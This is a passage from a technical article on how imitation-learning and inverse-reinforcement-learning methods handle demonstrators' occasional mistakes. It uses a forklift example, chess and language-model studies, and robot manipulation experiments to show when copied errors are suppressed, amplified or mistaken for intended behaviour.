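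The median has a similar weakness when an action has several parts. Gao and colleagues warn that minimizing absolute error gives the median of each coordinate separately, and that these medians may combine into an invalid sequence. For example, suppose three operators approach a crossing and each brakes hard once, the first at step one, the second at step two and the third at step three. At every step, two of the three aren't braking, so the median policy never brakes, although every demonstration was safe.

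Diffusion policies learn the whole distribution of actions and sample one by refining random noise in steps. They can therefore choose "left" or "right" without averaging the two, but they can also reproduce a mistake. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) trained the robot model OpenVLA with absolute error and with diffusion, and the two versions performed comparably in simulation. The researchers suggest that absolute error may smooth out noise in the demonstrations, while diffusion risks overfitting to poor behavior.

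The project page for *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a real-robot test of scooping pretzels. In some demonstrations, the demonstrator pushed the spoon in too deep to pull it out easily. The diffusion-based model π0 did the same in two of twelve trials, while the absolute-error policy learned a good depth and always succeeded. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the models also differ in architecture and earlier training. Two failures in twelve are also compatible with a true failure rate from 2% to 48%.

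### From probabilities to an action

A policy trained with log loss outputs a probability for each action, and something still has to pick one. Sampling picks each action with its stated probability, so a policy with q = p makes the mistake as often as the demonstrator. Greedy choice always takes the most likely action. Between these lies sampling at a temperature τ below 1, which raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two actions, the chance of the unsafe one becomes

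q^(1/τ) / (q^(1/τ) + (1 − q)^(1/τ)).

At τ = 0.5 this squares both probabilities. A 1% mistake becomes 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.9801), or about 0.01%.

| Local mistake rate | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 (plain sampling) | Temperature 0.5 | Always the most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 40% | 45% | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
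| 80% | 67% | 80% | 94% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature suppresses mistakes with a probability below 50% and amplifies those above it. A temperature above 1 does the reverse, and it amplifies rare mistakes the most. At τ = 2, a skip with a probability of 0.1% becomes about 31 times as frequent.

With more than two actions, a greedy policy can choose an unsafe action that operators take less than half the time, as long as they take it more often than any other single action. Suppose operators drive on at a corner 40% of the time, stop at the line 35% of the time, and creep forward to look 25% of the time. They act safely in 60% of cases, but a greedy policy always drives on. A policy that samples at τ = 0.5 drives on 46% of the time.

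The choice of temperature matters even more over a whole run, where H independent decisions include at least one mistake with probability

1 − (1 − q)^H.

The operator skips at least one stop in 18% of shifts. Sampling at temperature 0.5 lowers that to 0.02%, and sampling at temperature 2 raises it to 99.8%. A mistake with a one in 10,000 chance per token appears in 18% of 2,000-token texts. If the mistake can occur only in one kind of situation, H should count only the times that situation comes up.

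### All the skips at one corner

These calculations use the rate of mistakes in each situation, so the same overall rate of 0.1% can lead to opposite outcomes. If the 100 skips in the log of 100,000 corners are slips spread evenly over all corners, stopping is the most common action everywhere, and a greedy policy never skips a stop. If they all come from the late-shift habit at the loading dock, the greedy policy skips all 125 late-shift stops there, 25% more than the operator did.

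The local rate depends on what the learner can perceive. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that a student who can't see some of the teacher's information learns the teacher's average behavior over all the situations that look the same to the student. Hiding the clock therefore lowers the rate of the dock habit from 80% to 4%. The table shows the resulting number of skips per 100,000 corners.

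| What the learner perceives | Local rate at the dock | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Always the most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location and time of day | 80% | 100 | 118 | 125 |
| Location only | 4% | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| Only that the corner is blind | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 0 |

Under plain sampling, hiding the cue changes when and where the skips occur but doesn't eliminate them. If the policy sees only location, they occur at the dock at any hour, and if it sees neither location nor time, they occur at every blind corner. A greedy policy stops skipping as soon as its inputs no longer distinguish the situations in which the demonstrator skipped.

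Greedy action selection removes rare correct actions as readily as rare mistakes, so it isn't a safe way to remove mistakes. Suppose trucks may normally roll through a junction, but the operator brakes on the 2% of passes when another vehicle is audible. A learner without a microphone can't distinguish those passes from the rest. If it samples its actions, it brakes on a random 2% of passes, and if it is greedy, it never brakes.

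Weihs and colleagues give a starker example with four doors. The first door needs a long code and is worth 1 point. Of the other three, one is worth 2 points and two are worth −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door worth 2 points. The student can't see why the teacher chooses that door, so it picks among the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It would have earned 1 point each time if it had learned the code and opened the first door.

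More data can't bring the training loss to zero when two situations look identical to the student but the teacher acts differently in them. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) addresses this by training the teacher to rely only on information that the student can recover. That is possible for an AI demonstrator still in training, but not for an operator with established habits.

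A learner with memory can sometimes reconstruct the cue. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden causes that the expert sees from those the expert doesn't see, which act as noise in the demonstrations. A learner can infer something about the causes the expert sees from the history of the run. For example, a truck that counts the corners it has passed can estimate how late in the shift it is. Memory could therefore restore the 80% local rate at the dock even though the log doesn't record the time.

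### When the mistake spreads to similar situations

A neural network's prediction in one situation also depends on training examples from similar situations. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, studied image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. They found that a network's output probabilities resemble the mix of labels among the most similar training images, and that its final answer tends to be the most common of those labels. The network still reached about 100% accuracy when they changed 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits at random, but accuracy fell to about 80% when they changed the same number in concentrated groups. Their example of concentrated errors is an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat.

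A mistake can spread in this way to places where the demonstrator never made it. Suppose a corner by the cold store looks almost the same as the dock late in the shift, and the operator passed it 25 times and always stopped. If the network treats the two corners as the same, their combined skip rate is 100 in 150 passes, or 67%, and a greedy policy skips the stop at both. If the operator had instead passed the cold store 100 times and stopped every time, the combined rate would be 44% and the policy would stop at both.

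Greedy choice also filters out a slip only when correct actions outnumber it in similar examples. Suppose a network has memorized an unusual corner that appears only once in the log. If the operator skipped that stop, the greedy policy will skip it too, because skipping is the only action recorded there. Over many such corners, the policy skips at the operator's average rate of 0.1%. With three comparable records per corner, the policy would skip only if at least two of them were skips, which happens by chance about three times in a million.

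### Chess players with capped ratings

Pooling demonstrators can lower a local mistake rate if they err in different places. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on chess. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the text of game records, using a database of about one billion human games from Lichess. The networks saw neither a board nor the rules, and each learned only from players below a rating cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks then played the chess program Stockfish at sampling temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5, with 300 games per rating estimate.

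At temperature 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, higher than any player they had learned from. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

If every demonstrator contributes equally in every situation, plain sampling earns their average reward, which can't exceed that of the best demonstrator. Greedy choice, the limit as temperature approaches zero, picks the most common action instead. Zhang and colleagues proved that it can beat even a single demonstrator who usually acts optimally but sometimes picks at random, because the random errors never outnumber the best action. Their written formula for temperature differs from the usual one and, at temperature 1, would raise an action's probability from 1% to 27%, but the two formulas agree in the zero-temperature limit, which the proofs use.

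The gains came mostly from a few positions. For the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This is consistent with a player who plays reasonably until making one serious blunder.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. In positions with more than 100 recorded moves, the players below 1500 varied less in their choices than the weaker groups. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because most middle-game positions occur only once and had to be left out.

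Earlier work had used greedy choice to imitate people more closely. Each Maia network in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) learned from players in one rating band and chose the move it predicted a human was most likely to play. Such a network avoids one player's unusual blunder, but repeats any blunder that is the most common move at that level.

### Mistakes that demonstrators share

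Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, state the condition behind the chess result: low temperature removes demonstrators' errors if those errors are uncorrelated. They tested it with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and replaced the rest with random errors. A GPT-2 language model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. At temperature 1, it did about as well as the experts. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was still the most common.

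The same arithmetic applies to a warehouse with ten operators who contribute equally to the log. If each skips 80% of stops at a different corner, the pooled rate at each of those corners is 8%, and a greedy policy stops everywhere. If seven share the dock habit and the other three always stop there, the pooled rate is 56%, and the greedy policy never stops at the dock late in the shift.

Adding demonstrators does little once their mistakes are correlated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N voters, each correct with probability c, as

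c(1 − c)(1 + (N − 1)r)/N,

where r is the average correlation between two voters. If r is zero, the variance shrinks toward zero as N grows. Otherwise it levels off at c(1 − c)r. With r = 0.1, 100 voters are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of voters is worth more than ten.

AI demonstrators often share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among models that were more accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. These results concern quiz answers rather than unsafe actions, and the votes were taken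 among models that were already trained. But a greedy policy trained on equal shares of the models' answers would in effect choose the answer with the most votes.

Choosing dissimilar demonstrators helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest drop was 4.3 per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam. On that benchmark, the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer and got 1.2 fewer per 100 right.

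Abreu and colleagues describe another way to overcome shared misconceptions, in which experts write mostly about what they know. Their simulated experts each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but with enough experts who kept to their own fields, the model became almost perfectly accurate. In the warehouse, this would mean taking most of the dock records from the three operators who stop there. When all ten operators supply equal shares, 56% of the dock records show a skip, so the greedy policy skips. If the three careful operators supplied half of the dock records, the skip rate would fall to 40%, and the greedy policy would stop at the dock.

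## Measured cases in robots and driving

A learner that can't observe time treats every visit to the same place as the same situation. In the 2026 MetaFine Open Competition, which tests precise manipulation in a simulator, a robot policy couldn't tell how long it had been waiting and failed all 240 of its trials. In the contest's hardest task, a robot arm has to insert a letter-shaped peg into a slot with about 4 mm of clearance. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that finished second, under the name Team Friday.

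Team Friday's demonstrator was a script that knew the exact position of every object and almost always succeeded. Once the peg was in its slot, the script held it still for 10 to 15 steps before opening the gripper. One student network trained on such demonstrations typically put the peg in the slot and then kept holding it until time ran out. The pause was a regular part of the script rather than a rare mistake, and it did no harm in the demonstrations.

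### How a short pause becomes permanent

The student had no memory. Its inputs were a camera image, the arm's joint positions and a code for the letter. It predicted 32 actions, carried out the first eight and then read its inputs again. None of these inputs changed during a pause.

Suppose the script holds still for 20 steps, within the range of its longest waits. The log then contains 21 frames that look the same, and the next action is "hold" in 20 of them and "open" in one. The eighth action from each frame is "hold" in 13 cases and "open" in eight. Team Friday trained the gripper on this task with absolute error, which favors the median, so the best-fitting student holds for all eight actions. The image then looks the same, so the student makes the same prediction and keeps holding until the time limit. A student that sampled one action at a time would open with probability 1/21 at each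 step, and its average wait would match the script's.

A three-step pause leaves only four identical frames. The third action from each frame is "open" in three of the four cases, so the student lets go. By the same arithmetic, any pause shorter than 15 steps should end within eight actions, so the script's hold of 10 to 15 steps is a borderline case. Other waits that looked similar may have decided the outcome.

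Team Friday changed the script so that it waited at most three steps, released the peg as soon as it was in place, and closed the fingers while the arm was still moving. This removed the stalls, which had also caused about a third of the failures in a switch-flipping task. Before the change, a version of the letter policy trained on 4,067 episodes solved 34 of 80 test episodes. The next version in the team's results, trained on 3,818 episodes, solved 61 of 80. The team had also added noise to the demonstrated descents and new corrections, so the improvement can't be attributed to the shorter pauses alone.

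The pause may have had a purpose, since letting go too early is also a mistake. *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry. Its developers also shortened unnecessary pauses. They found that their policy sometimes released the letter "o" before it was fully in the slot, so they revised the demonstrations to seat it first. Team Friday's final version likewise released the peg only once it was seated.

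### An arm that never started

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured a similar effect on a physical arm. An operator recorded demonstrations of putting a green ball in a basket, and each recording began before the operator had moved. These idle lead-ins had a median length of 2.8 seconds and made up 17.4% of all frames. Diffusion policies trained on the recordings failed to start moving in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the lead-ins from the same demonstrations and repeated the training, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 trials, and its success rate rose from 3 in 110 to 49 in 150.

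More demonstrations didn't solve the problem, because each new recording also contained a pause. With 200 untrimmed demonstrations, the arm still failed to start in 18 of 20 trials.

The policy exaggerated the operator's pause. At 30 frames per second, a 2.8-second lead-in lasts 84 frames, and the policy carried out 24 actions before predicting again. For about 29% of the idle frames, the operator therefore started moving within the next 24 actions. A policy that reproduced those frequencies would almost certainly start within the 30-second limit, which allows about 37 predictions. The chance that none of them would start the movement is roughly four in a million.

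Cowling doesn't have a full explanation for the freezing. The diffusion policy predicted 1.6 seconds ahead, less than the typical lead-in, so many of its training examples contained no movement. SmolVLA, a pretrained robot model that also predicted about 1.6 seconds ahead, froze in 94 of 200 trials. A third policy, ACT, predicted 3.3 seconds ahead and never froze. But π0.5, another pretrained model, also never froze, even though it predicted no further ahead than SmolVLA.

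Lighting also affected the results. The tests took place in dimmer light than the recordings, and when the light was made brighter, five of the untrimmed diffusion models started in 16 of 50 trials, up from 2 of 50. Cowling tested the trimmed and untrimmed models on different days, but an untrimmed model retrained as a control and tested alongside the trimmed ones froze in 9 of 10 trials. Two other retrained untrimmed models froze in only 8 of 20, so the lead-in doesn't always cause freezing.

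Pauses can be most harmful at the hardest points of a task. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that trained policies often stall where the expert made small movements, and that these places often demand precision. A demonstrator who slows down there to be careful may end up teaching the policy to stop.

### Causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when a learner bases its actions on something that accompanied the demonstrator's choice instead of on what caused it. For example, a truck operator who stops at blind corners also slows down before each one. A learner could fit the recorded driving by stopping whenever the truck is already slowing, without looking for the corner. If it then approached a corner without slowing, it would not stop.

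Team Friday had this problem in the switch task. The script always began its push 4 cm above the switch, so "move 4 cm" and "push until you reach the switch" produced the same demonstrations. The student learned the fixed distance. When it started 10 mm off, its push ended 11 mm off and missed the switch. The team then varied the starting distance between 2.5 and 7 cm, so the student had to estimate the distance from the image. Together with the shorter waits, this raised successes from 439 to 497 in 500 paired tests, although the new dataset was also twice as large.

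Even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes, a learner can go wrong because it can't perceive what the demonstrator is responding to, as with the truck that had no microphone at the junction. *IGDrivSim* (2024) demonstrates this in a driving benchmark that uses recordings of real human drivers. It restricts what a simulated car can observe, so the car sees less than the human did. Behavior cloning then struggled to learn good driving from the human demonstrations alone.

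### Better and worse operators

The pauses and the fixed push came from demonstrators who succeeded almost every time. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared operators of different skill. Its benchmark, robomimic, includes demonstrations by six people who controlled robot arms remotely. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. In the Can task, the arm moves a can from one bin to another. In the harder Square task, it places a square nut on a rod.

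The researchers trained two behavior cloning policies, one that used only the current observation and one that had a memory of earlier observations. The table shows their success rates.

| Training demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Square, no memory | Square, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from experienced operators | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 from adequate operators | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
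| 100 from inexperienced operators | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 experienced + 100 inexperienced | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding 100 demonstrations from inexperienced operators to the 100 from experienced ones made the policy without memory worse on both tasks but improved the policy with memory. A likely reason is that people don't act on the current view alone. An operator who has just missed a grasp may behave differently from one who is about to try for the first time, even if the scene looks the same.

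These figures overstate how well the policies perform, because each is the best result from any point in training, averaged over three runs. They also don't give a mistake rate, because they compare groups of operators rather than counted errors. Inexperienced operators took longer, and differences in skill can include missed grasps.

One robomimic dataset has a known failure rate. A single operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one successful and one that ended with the can thrown outside the bin. Trained on this dataset, the policy without memory succeeded 64% of the time and the one with memory 70%. Both failed less often than the demonstrator, who failed in half of the recordings. Some of the policies' failures may have been errors other than throwing the can away. But the policy with memory succeeded 99.3% of the time when trained on 100 demonstrations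 from experienced operators, so the failed demonstrations probably account for most of the drop to 70%.

### Varying the share of weaker demonstrations

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the robomimic recordings to measure how the harm varies with the share of demonstrations from inexperienced operators. For the Square task, they trained policies on 12 to 100 demonstrations, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% from those operators. They then calculated how many demonstrations each mixture needed to match the success rate of a set recorded only by experienced operators. The figures for the 50% mixture combine their separate estimates.

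| Share from inexperienced operators | Equivalent to 100 experienced demonstrations, 25-second limit | Same, 100-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | about 138 | about 119 |
| 100% | 155 | 111 |

The time limit matters because the policies copied the operators' slowness. After grasping the nut, policies trained on inexperienced operators' demonstrations took 1.95 times as long to finish as those trained on experienced operators' demonstrations. The ratio for the operators themselves was 1.74. Many attempts that counted as failures after 25 seconds would have succeeded with more time.

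*Offline Imitation Learning Through Graph Search and Retrieval* (2024) suggested that slow or corrected demonstrations barely reduce the success rate if they all end in success. The results for Square mostly support this, but the results for Can don't, because training only on inexperienced demonstrators' data still took 1.61 times as many demonstrations with a 100-second limit, down from 1.88 times with a 25-second limit.

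The mixture did worse than a simple average would predict. If each demonstration had been as useful in the mixture as it was within its own group, a half-and-half set for Square would have needed 122 demonstrations at the 25-second limit, but it needed about 13% more. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, the mixed set produced a success rate of 47%, lower than both the inexperienced set (52%) and the experienced set (57%).

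A plausible reason is that fast and slow operators give conflicting examples for the same situation. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect with the two experienced operators. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on just one of them did better than a policy trained on both. Unlike the chess players' scattered blunders, differences in speed don't cancel out when operators' demonstrations are pooled.

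Guo and colleagues found that adding weaker demonstrations to an existing set from experienced operators still raised success in all four of their comparisons. In one, adding 40 demonstrations from inexperienced operators helped about as much as adding 18 from experienced ones.

In *AWLS*, Tang, He and colleagues (2026) controlled the flaw more tightly by taking good and bad demonstrations from the same expert, a trained policy. On four simulated tasks, they added slowly varying random noise to the policy's actions until its success rate fell from nearly 100% to between 14% and 19%. They then replaced increasing shares of the clean demonstrations with noisy ones while keeping the total fixed, and every method they tested did worse as the noisy share rose. Behavior cloning produced some movements that resembled the clean demonstrations and others that resembled the noisy ones. This kind of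 noise doesn't reproduce human faults such as hesitating or taking a detour.

None of these studies measured the effect of mistakes as rare as the forklift operator's. The smallest nonzero share of weaker operators' demonstrations that Guo and colleagues tried was 25%, and most of the individual actions in those demonstrations were probably fine.

### Mistakes followed by a correction

In *From Virtual Demonstration to Real-World Manipulation Using LSTM and MDN*, Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2018) deliberately kept flawed demonstrations. One person used a mouse and keyboard to control a simulated gripper and recorded 650 demonstrations of putting a box on a shelf and 1,614 of pushing a box into position. The person sometimes missed a grasp, dropped the box or pushed it too far, then tried to correct the error. The researchers also kept attempts that never succeeded.

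The trained policy also retried after errors. For example, if the gripper slid past the box without turning it, the policy pushed again from a point closer to the middle. In simulation, it succeeded in all 20 trials of the shelf task and 95% of the pushing trials. On a physical robot, the rates were 80% and 60%. Memory was again important, since a similar network without it succeeded in only 15% of the pushing trials in simulation.

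Rahmatizadeh and colleagues argue that the robot would rarely have finished a task without correcting itself. Their experiment shows that a policy can learn from flawed recordings and still succeed most of the time. It doesn't show how much those recordings helped, because the researchers didn't count the demonstrator's mistakes or train a second policy on clean demonstrations alone.

A corrected mistake gives the learner two separate lessons. The frames before the error teach it to make the mistake, and the frames after it teach it how to recover. Let e be the rate at which the learner gets into trouble through its own errors, p the rate at which it gets there by copying the demonstrator's mistake, and r the share of such troubles from which it recovers. Its rate of unrecovered errors is then

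(e + p)(1 − r).

Suppose a learner trained only on perfect demonstrations makes errors in 5% of runs and never recovers, so it fails in 5% of runs. If adding demonstrations with corrected mistakes causes errors in another 2% of runs but teaches the learner to recover four times out of five, its failure rate falls to 1.4%. Training on the corrections but not the mistakes would reduce it to 1%.

A skipped stop usually offers no such benefit. If the operator drives through the corner and carries on, the frames that follow show ordinary driving, so the learner has no recovery to copy. The log does contain a useful correction if the operator notices the error, brakes and reverses, but a learner that copies the whole sequence could still hit someone in the crossing before it brakes.

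Both leading MetaFine teams deliberately set up errors, such as a peg lowered in the wrong place, and recorded the expert recovering. They trained on the recoveries but excluded the actions that had led to the errors. Zheng and colleagues also let the trained policy make its own errors and recorded the expert taking over from there, much as DAgger does. In a block-sorting task, their policy sometimes closed its gripper on nothing when other blocks were close by. After they added recoveries from these empty grasps and revised the expert's approach, successes in crowded scenes rose from 313 of 348 to all 348.

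A correction can also cause a new problem if it conflicts with the ordinary demonstrations. When Team Friday's script took over from the student in the letter task, it first rose to 2 cm above the grasping position, but in normal demonstrations it descended directly. The student learned both movements, and in 48 of 83 failures it hovered between them, 1.5 to 2 cm above the peg. The team then changed the script to continue from the current height and collected another round of corrections. The number of episodes in which the student never grasped the peg fell from 88 to 11 out of 480.

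## Inferring goals from a demonstrator who sometimes errs

A cloned policy captures what the operator did at each corner but not the reason, which inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer. If the learner infers that stopping matters to the operator, a planner can stop at every corner, including those where the operator mistakenly failed to stop. If it infers that stopping matters little, the planner may skip stops far more often than the operator did. The outcome depends largely on what the learner assumes about how demonstrators choose their actions.

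### Matching feature averages

Abbeel and Ng describe each situation by a list of features φ, numbers between 0 and 1, such as whether the car has just hit something. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, w · φ, with unknown weights w. A policy's total reward is then w · μ, where μ lists the policy's average total for each feature over a run, with later steps counting less. Two policies with the same μ earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so matching the expert's μ is enough to match the expert's performance.

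The algorithm works in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature averages.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, plan the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

An engineer can then inspect the list of policies and pick one. Alternatively, the program can mix the policies so that their combined averages match the expert's. It picks one policy at random at the start of each run and keeps it until the end.

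If the only feature in the forklift example is a skipped stop and the search begins with a policy that never stops, the first weights penalize skipping, and the planner returns a policy that always stops. The operator's skip rate of 0.1% lies between the rates of these two policies, so a mixture of them can match it, and the search ends. The mixture uses the policy that never stops in one shift out of 1,000. Its average skip rate equals the operator's, but it skips 200 stops in a row during that shift. An engineer who inspected the list of policies would choose the one that always stops, which would eliminate the mistake.

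Abbeel and Ng also calculated how many runs are enough to estimate the expert's averages. With k features, a discount factor γ and confidence 1 − δ, the number is

2k log(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

With two features and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a skip rate at most 0.1 percentage points above the operator's takes about 17.5 million runs. This is a worst-case figure, but it shows that guarantees about averages are weak for rare events.

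### Better actions are exponentially more likely

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning matches the same averages with a single policy that is otherwise as random as possible. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a run grows exponentially with its total reward:

P(run) = e^(reward of the run) / Z,

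where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible runs. Training raises the probability of the demonstrated runs. The gradient for each weight is the demonstrated feature count minus the count the model expects, so training settles where the two are equal. If skipping one stop doesn't affect later corners, the resulting policy skips each one independently with probability 0.1%. Like behavior cloning with log loss, it copies the operator's rate, and it spreads the skips out instead of putting them all in one shift.

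A Bayesian version applies the exponential rule to single actions. Ramachandran and Amir proposed it in 2007, and Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, restate it as follows:

P(action | situation) = e^(βQ(action)) / sum over all actions of e^(βQ(action)).

Q is the expected total reward from taking an action and then acting optimally. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action, from choosing at random when β = 0 to almost always choosing the best action when β is large. The learner starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded actions under that function.

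At a blind corner there are two actions. Let c be β times the advantage of stopping over driving on. The predicted skip rate is then 1/(1 + e^c). Compare two possible rewards:

- "Skipping is very bad" has c = 6.9 and predicts 0.1% skips.
- "Skipping is harmless" has c = 0 and predicts 50% skips.

A recorded skip is 500 times as likely under the second reward as under the first, which adds log 500, or 6.2 nats, of evidence for "harmless". A recorded stop is about half as likely under the second reward, which removes 0.69 nats. "Harmless" therefore wins only if the share of skips exceeds

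0.69 / (6.2 + 0.69) = 10%.

In a log of 1,000 corners with one skip, the evidence favors "very bad" by 685 nats, which no reasonable prior could reverse. The result is less secure in a short log. With one skip and nine stops, the two rewards explain the log almost equally well, and one skip and four stops favor "harmless" by about 31 to 1.

The 10% threshold depends on how careful the operator is assumed to be under the "very bad" reward, and is generally close to 0.69/c. If c is 3.5, which predicts a 3% skip rate, the threshold is 19%. If c is 13.8, which predicts one skip in a million, it is 5%. The closer to perfect a learner assumes the demonstrator to be, the fewer mistakes it needs to see before inferring that they are harmless.

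### The price of a skipped stop

A real learner considers many possible penalties rather than two. The one that best fits a skip rate of p is

c = log((1 − p)/p),

which is 6.9 at p = 0.001. A planner that always takes the action with the highest reward stops whenever c is positive, so at ordinary corners it drops the mistake. If the reward can distinguish the loading dock late in the shift from other corners, the operator's 80% skip rate there gives c = −1.4. Skipping then counts as desirable, and the planner does it every time.

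A positive c is still finite, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. To express the penalty in seconds, the learner needs other choices in the log. Suppose the operator chooses between two routes and, nine times out of ten, takes the one that is 22 seconds faster. By the exponential rule, 22 seconds are worth log 9, or 2.2 units, so each second is worth 0.1. Skipping a stop normally saves three seconds, yet the operator avoids it by a margin of 6.9 units. The penalty for skipping must therefore be 7.2 units, equivalent to 72 seconds.

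| Skip rate in the log | Best-fitting c | Time saving above which the planner skips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 95 seconds |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 72 seconds |
| 1% | 4.6 | 49 seconds |
| 10% | 2.2 | 25 seconds |
| 50% | 0 | 3 seconds |
| 80% | −1.4 | skips even if it loses 10 seconds |

In a new warehouse, stopping at a certain corner might mean missing the goods lift and waiting two minutes for the next one. A planner with the reward inferred at p = 0.001 would drive through that corner every time. Greater care by the operator helps surprisingly little, because the inferred penalty for skipping a stop depends on the logarithm of the skip rate, so each tenfold reduction in skips adds only 23 seconds. Even if the operator skipped just one stop in a million, the penalty would be 141 seconds.

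The exponential rule produces this tradeoff because it treats every skipped stop as evidence that stopping wasn't overwhelmingly better. An operator who was distracted for a moment made no such judgment, but the learner still uses the rate of distraction to infer how much safety the operator would trade for time.

If a log contains no skips, a larger penalty always fits slightly better, so no finite penalty fits best. The learner's prior then determines the penalty it infers.

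### Rules that a single mistake can erase

A learner can infer a hard constraint, an action the demonstrator never takes whatever the reward, instead of weighing safety against other goals. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start from a known reward, such as finishing quickly, and a model in which a run's probability grows exponentially with its reward. They then look for rules that make the recorded runs more probable. Forbidding runs that the demonstrator never took shifts their probability to the remaining runs, so the best rule forbids as much of the behavior the model expects as possible while still allowing every recorded run.

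The forklift's reward for speed makes driving on worth 0.3 units more than stopping, so the unconstrained model predicts skipped stops at 57% of blind corners. Adding the rule "never drive on at a blind corner" makes each recorded stop more than twice as likely. After 1,000 blind corners without a skipped stop, the evidence for the rule is overwhelming.

A single skipped stop prevents the learner from inferring the rule that it must stop. A run that breaks a rule has probability zero under that rule, so 99,999 stops can't make up for one skip. Scobee and Sastry write that "all provided demonstrations must perfectly respect a constraint" for their method to learn it. Without the rule, the planner has only the reward for speed, so one recorded mistake can change its behavior from never skipping a stop to skipping every one.

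More data hurts here instead of helping, because a longer log is more likely to contain a skip. At p = 0.001, only about one in 22,000 logs of 10,000 corners would contain no skips. A hard constraint corresponds to letting c grow without limit in the earlier threshold of 0.69/c, so the share of mistakes needed to overturn the rule falls to zero.

Narrower rules may survive, because the method also considers constraints on individual situations. If a log has 100,000 passes divided equally among 50 blind corners, and 100 slips are spread at random, each corner has two slips on average. The rule survives only at the roughly seven corners with none. If all 100 slips happened at the dock, the rule survives at the other 49 corners.

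Scobee and Sastry tested the method on demonstrations that obeyed the constraints. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the method found most of the constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on one diagonal move because the demonstrators would hardly ever have made that move anyway. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle but also marked as forbidden three squares that weren't part of it.

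Other methods use similar reasoning. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) searches for paths that score better on the task's objective than the one the demonstrator took, and infers that they must break an unknown constraint. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, label everything in the demonstrations as allowed and train a classifier to separate it from forbidden behavior. They present it as an advantage that their method never classifies a demonstration as forbidden. If the operator sometimes errs, every recorded skip therefore becomes an example of permitted driving.

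### Constraints for demonstrators who break them

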